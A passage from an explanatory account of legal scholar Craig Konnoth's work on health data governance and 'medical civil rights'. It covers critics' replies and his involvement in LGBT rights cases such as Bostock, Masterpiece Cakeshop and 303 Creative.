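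Konnoth's second remedy would give states a say in systems they do not run. At a minimum, federal agencies would consult states informally, for example at roundtables. More formally, they could appoint state representatives to their advisory committees. A stronger version would let a majority of the states on the coordinator's board veto its decisions, after which the health department would have to step in. He takes the idea partly from a 1994 Connecticut law, which let a majority of a private advisory board send a disputed decision to senior state health officials. A veto would give states real influence but could delay the common rules the network needs.

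Konnoth's third remedy is to let states sue firms. Congress gave state attorneys general the power to enforce HIPAA in 2009, and they have won settlements while federal enforcement has slowed. Extending this power to claims data would be harder, because ERISA gives states almost no right to sue and the Supreme Court has held that agencies alone cannot create new rights to sue. Konnoth replies that a state could sue on the Department of Labor's behalf, which the Court has not explicitly forbidden. For the national network, he proposes a clause in the coordinator's contract that would let states sue if it failed to enforce the rules. The health department, whose weak oversight is the reason Konnoth thinks states need the clause, would have to agree to it.

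## Medical arguments for civil rights

Konnoth, whose work on data concerns how law should govern medicine, also studies how people use medicine to make legal claims. In *Medicalization and the New Civil Rights* (2020), he brings together claims that earlier scholars had studied separately, in fields such as obesity and transgender rights, and calls them medical civil rights. By his account, the legal scholars who had directly addressed this use of medicine all criticized it, and he set out to defend it.

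The claims vary widely. A worker who is always tired may be refused disability benefits until a doctor diagnoses chronic fatigue syndrome, a condition that was contested until recently. Students in Compton, California, sued their school district over the psychological trauma that racism, poverty and homelessness had caused them. They argued that disability law required the district to help, and in 2015 a federal judge let the case go ahead.

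Many medical civil rights claims are also disability claims, but the two categories differ. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), the main federal law against disability discrimination, a diagnosed condition must substantially limit what a person can do to count as a disability. In a 2024 episode of UVA Law's podcast, *‘Common Law’ S6 E7*, Konnoth pointed out that Medicaid patients can get some help with housing without meeting any such definition.

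Medical civil rights also differ from a general right to health care, which would entitle everyone to treatment. Versteeg and Zackin call it almost a truism that the US Constitution protects no such right. The claimants Konnoth discusses mostly rely on particular statutes and often want something other than treatment, such as an apartment or protection at work.

Konnoth argues that American law protects sick people better than it protects the poor or the unemployed, partly because the public blames the sick less for their situation. A diagnosis also makes a claim look objective. As in his theory of privacy, he cares about what official acts express. He says that when the government takes over the cost of a misfortune, it signals that the people who suffer it are not at fault.

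### Housing as a medical expense

Federal law normally prohibits Medicaid from paying for room and board. But a patient with diabetes or a broken arm is hard to treat without somewhere to live, so officials can count some housing costs as health spending. Homelessness has a diagnosis code. According to a 2024 Vox article that Portside republished, the federal agency in charge of Medicaid has accepted since 2015 that Medicaid funds can cover moving costs and security deposits. The Biden administration used waivers of the normal rules to let some states pay rent as well. In March 2025 the Trump administration withdrew the guidance behind that policy.

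The medical argument can help secure funding, but it doesn't increase the supply of housing. *Medicaid Waivers and Tenancy Supports for the Homeless* (2021) identified seven obstacles to programs of this kind, including housing supply, opposition from neighbors and the difficulty of keeping homeless people enrolled in Medicaid. The health benefits are also uncertain. In *Rental Housing Deposits and Health Care Use*, a study of a California program, Knox, Hernandez and colleagues described the existing evidence on deposits as limited.

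### How medicine changes and law follows

Konnoth told UVA Law that medicine has its "own normative logic," which lawyers have traditionally ignored by assuming that the law sets rules and doctors follow them. Doctors also make judgments about what is normal and who is at fault. Social movements can change those judgments, and courts and legislatures may then adopt the new ones.

His clearest example is post-traumatic stress disorder, which he discusses in *Medical Civil Rights as a Site of Activism* (2020). In the 1970s, psychiatrists and Vietnam veterans' organizations campaigned together for the psychiatric profession to recognize the condition. The new diagnosis attributed it to the traumatic event instead of a weakness in the soldier. Gay activists similarly protested the classification of homosexuality as a mental disorder, which American psychiatrists dropped in 1973. In 2015, when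 the Supreme Court established a right to same-sex marriage in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, Justice Anthony Kennedy cited psychiatrists' newer view that sexual orientation is immutable.

The same process can take rights away. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court upheld a Virginia law that authorized the sterilization of Carrie Buck, an 18-year-old whom officials had labeled "feeble minded." Eugenics was respectable among doctors at the time, and the law followed medical opinion. Konnoth himself cites the forced sterilization of women of color. He believes that over the past century medicine has moved from justifying the loss of liberty toward supporting rights, and that activists must keep it moving in that direction, though his theory does not guarantee that they will succeed.

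Activists have used medical language well outside medical settings. By late 2020, more than 130 states and localities had declared racism a public health emergency. In his project for the Greenwall Foundation, Konnoth examines how advocates who make such claims and professional bioethicists might influence each other's arguments.

### The critics and Konnoth's replies

Allison Hoffman, a health law scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, found it plausible that medical claims were winning benefits, but in *How Medicalization of Civil Rights Could Disappoint* (2020) she worried about the long run. Medicine usually treats one patient at a time, after the harm has occurred. If racism gives Black men more heart disease, the medical remedy might be free aspirin, which would do nothing about the racism. Likewise, Medicaid can help only one person or family at a time with housing.

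Konnoth replied that disability claims can produce remedies of different scales, from a special chair for one worker to a ramp for an office or new practices across a company. He regards the ADA itself as a vast structural change. He added that other civil rights law has the same weakness, as Hoffman had acknowledged. That makes medical claims no worse than the alternatives, but they may still draw attention away from larger reforms.

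Hoffman also feared that the law would overlook discrimination that causes no measurable illness. She drew a comparison with injury law, where courts long refused to compensate most emotional harm unless the victim was also physically injured. Konnoth pointed out that the ADA covers mental conditions, because Congress rejected an attempt by Senator Jesse Helms and his allies to exclude them.

Hoffman's other comparison was with long-term care. Public insurance has favored nursing homes over help with bathing or cooking at home, which officials considered "custodial" and not medical. Konnoth drew the opposite lesson, that Medicaid started paying for care at home once people framed it as medical. Hoffman's account does not support this reading, because she attributes the shift largely to a 1999 Supreme Court ruling that gave people with mental disabilities a right to live outside institutions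 where feasible.

Konnoth and Hoffman also disagreed about whether a diagnosis reduces blame. Konnoth had argued that politicians treated opioid addiction more leniently than crack addiction because they saw it as a medical problem. Hoffman thought race explained at least as much of the difference, since the public associated crack with Black users and opioids with white ones. She also cited a survey in which Americans were as likely to blame people addicted to painkillers as the doctors who overprescribed them. Konnoth answered that race has its effect partly through medicine, because Black people find it harder to claim rights by describing their problems in medical terms.

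Rabia Belt and Doron Dorfman, who study disability law, doubted that the benefits were as large as they seemed. In *Reweighing Medical Civil Rights* (2020), they noted that plaintiffs under the ADA must first prove that they have a disability, while the Civil Rights Act does not require this. In 1999 the Supreme Court raised this barrier by telling courts to consider how well a person functioned with medication or aids. Congress had written the ADA for at least 43 million people, but under the Court's reading it covered no more than 13.5 million. A diagnosis can also count against someone in immigration or child custody proceedings, and Belt and Dorfman added institutionalization, forced medication and sterilization to these dangers.

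Konnoth saw the ADA's later history as evidence for his position. In 2008 Congress overturned the Court's narrow reading of the law, with unanimous consent in the Senate, and President George W. Bush signed the bill.

He also thought Belt and Dorfman had confused his position with what disability scholars call the medical model, which treats disability as something to cure in the patient's body. Under that model, a deaf person needs a cochlear implant, while under the rival social model, society should provide sign language services. Konnoth argued that medicine has absorbed much of the social model. Insurers now pay for some housing support, and former patients sit on state mental health councils.

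Konnoth denied wanting more people to make medical claims and said each person has to weigh the risks. On the UVA Law podcast, he said that someone already on Medicaid risks little by asking for housing help, unless they are an immigrant or in a custody dispute. This is sensible advice for an individual, but doctors still decide who qualifies. Karen Tani, the legal historian who appeared with him, questioned whether policymakers would ever let disabled people help define disability, given the old suspicion that claimants are faking.

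### Race and the double bind

In *Race and Medical Double-Binds* (2021), Konnoth addresses a long-standing disagreement about medicine among advocates for racial justice. When the Food and Drug Administration considered BiDil, a heart drug for Black patients, the NAACP supported approval. The legal scholar Dorothy Roberts opposed approval because it revived the idea that races differ biologically. Konnoth thinks both were right, the NAACP about the danger of neglect and Roberts about the danger of stigma.

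He explains how both can be right by borrowing the idea of a double bind, which the anthropologist Gregory Bateson and his colleagues described in 1956. In a double bind, someone in authority makes two conflicting demands of a person who cannot easily leave. In Bateson's example, a mother tells her child that she loves them while her body language shows aversion.

Konnoth argues that medicine puts Black Americans in a double bind. They must appear vulnerable to get care, but appearing vulnerable feeds old claims that they are biologically inferior. Lawyers know this kind of bind from *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989). Ann Hopkins wanted to become a partner at an accounting firm, a job that called for aggressiveness, but the firm told her to walk, talk and dress more femininely. Konnoth's argument contrasts with some scholars' earlier suggestion that such binds, in which one dominant group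 makes both demands, affect women more than racial minorities.

Defenders of slavery called Black people diseased and mentally inferior, but also so hardy that they could work in conditions that would kill white men. Doctors had a diagnosis, drapetomania, for enslaved people who tried to escape.

Konnoth sees a similar pattern in schools. Black students are 20 percent less likely to be diagnosed with autism, which brings extra help. By some accounts, they are twice as likely to be labeled emotionally disturbed or intellectually disabled, which brings less help and more discipline. In early drug trials, where the risks are high, Black Americans' share of participants is nearly twice their share of the population. Their share of participants drops in later trials, where patients are more likely to benefit. This resembles the overinclusion that Konnoth had criticized in research databases.

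These figures suggest unequal treatment, but they do not alone show that anyone is making contradictory demands. Masking during the COVID-19 pandemic is a better example. Early on, health officials asked the public to wear homemade masks. Researchers found that some people considered Black men more threatening in bandanas or cloth masks, while masks did not change how threatening white men seemed. Police confronted Black people both for wearing masks and for not wearing them. Konnoth recognizes that this bind came from racial profiling as well as medicine.

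Konnoth writes that nobody can ever escape a double bind, yet he also wants to disrupt the one that medicine creates. The two statements are consistent if a patient cannot escape alone but a movement can change what medicine requires. He asks activists to work inside medical institutions to correct doctors' false beliefs and secure more respect for patients' dignity and autonomy. In a shorter version of the argument, Konnoth (2020) had compared any solution to "walking the tightrope." The essay leaves the details to later work.

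### LGBT rights in court

Medical arguments have both helped and hurt LGBT people in the cases closest to Konnoth's work. In *Pickup v. Brown*, he helped California oppose Supreme Court review of a challenge to a state law that bars licensed therapists from trying to change the sexual orientation of patients under 18. California relied on professional bodies that considered such therapy ineffective and potentially harmful. The challengers argued that the law restricted therapists' speech and parents' choices. The Ninth Circuit treated the therapy as professional conduct, which states may regulate, and upheld the law. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2014. Konnoth wrote about religion and psychiatry in these disputes in a 2017 book chapter.

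In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court rejected the Ninth Circuit's approach and sided 8–1 with Kaley Chiles, a Christian counselor in Colorado who uses only talk therapy. Colorado defended its similar ban as an ordinary rule about safe treatment. The majority held that, as applied to Chiles, the law allowed one viewpoint and forbade another, so the lower courts had to apply a much stricter test. At the hearing, Justice Samuel Alito recalled that many doctors once thought people with low IQs should not have children. He saw the history of eugenics as a reason to distrust the kind of professional consensus California had relied on in *Pickup*.

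Konnoth also coauthored a 2018 article in *Pediatrics* on the ethics of treating transgender youth for gender dysphoria, the distress that can arise when a person's gender identity differs from their sex assigned at birth. According to UVA Law, the article recommended a registry to track how children fare under different treatments.

The strength of the evidence became a central issue in *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025). Tennessee had banned puberty blockers and hormones as treatments for gender dysphoria in minors but let doctors prescribe the same drugs for other conditions. The challengers called this sex discrimination because a teenager's access to testosterone, for example, depended on their sex at birth. Tennessee answered that the treatments were risky and unproven and that it was protecting children. The Court upheld the ban 6–3, reasoning that the law classified people by age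 and medical use, which called for only light review, and that legislators may act when the science is uncertain. The diagnosis hurt the patients' case because it helped the majority describe the ban as a rule about medicine instead of sex. Hoffman had warned that courts can use medical claims to deny civil rights as easily as to support them.

Konnoth's side won one of the three cases in which he filed amicus briefs as a professor. That case was *R.G. & G.R. Harris Funeral Homes v. EEOC*, in which he represented law and history professors supporting Aimee Stephens, whose employer fired her after she said she would live as a woman. Stephens argued that firing someone for being transgender is sex discrimination under the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The employer replied that Congress had not meant "sex" to cover this when it passed the Act, and that only Congress should change the law. The Supreme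 Court ruled for Stephens 6–3 in 2020, in the decision now known as *Bostock v. Clayton County*.

While preparing the brief, Konnoth talked with other LGBT rights lawyers about how to protect claims under the ADA whether Stephens won or lost. The ADA can require employers to make accommodations, such as an all-gender restroom, that the 1964 act does not. Belt and Dorfman objected that transgender workers would need a formal diagnosis, which some cannot afford and others do not want. Konnoth replied that transgender activists disagree about giving up medical categories. When the World Health Organization stopped classifying transgender identity as a mental disorder, it kept a separate category so patients could still get care.

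The other two briefs supported Colorado's antidiscrimination law in cases that were not about medicine. In *Masterpiece Cakeshop v. Colorado Civil Rights Commission* (2018), Konnoth represented Colorado organizations that supported the commission and a gay couple. The baker Jack Phillips had refused to make the couple a wedding cake. The commission's lawyers argued that a shop open to the public must serve customers regardless of sexual orientation. Phillips saw his cakes as artistic expression and said the law forced him to celebrate a marriage that his faith rejected. The Court ruled for him 7–2 because state officials had shown hostility to his religion, but left the free speech question open. While the case was pending, Konnoth argued in the *Washington Post* that gay rights would win whatever the Court decided.

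*303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023) makes that prediction look too hopeful. Lorie Smith wanted to design wedding websites, but only for marriages between a man and a woman. At the request of the American Civil Liberties Union, Konnoth filed a brief in the federal appeals court in 2020 for constitutional and civil rights professors who supported Colorado. The state argued that Smith could choose what to design but had to sell it to everyone. Smith said she would gladly work for gay clients on other projects and objected only to the message. The appeals court ruled for Colorado, but the Supreme Court reversed 6–3 on free speech grounds. States can still require businesses to serve gay customers but cannot force a designer like Smith to create a message she rejects.
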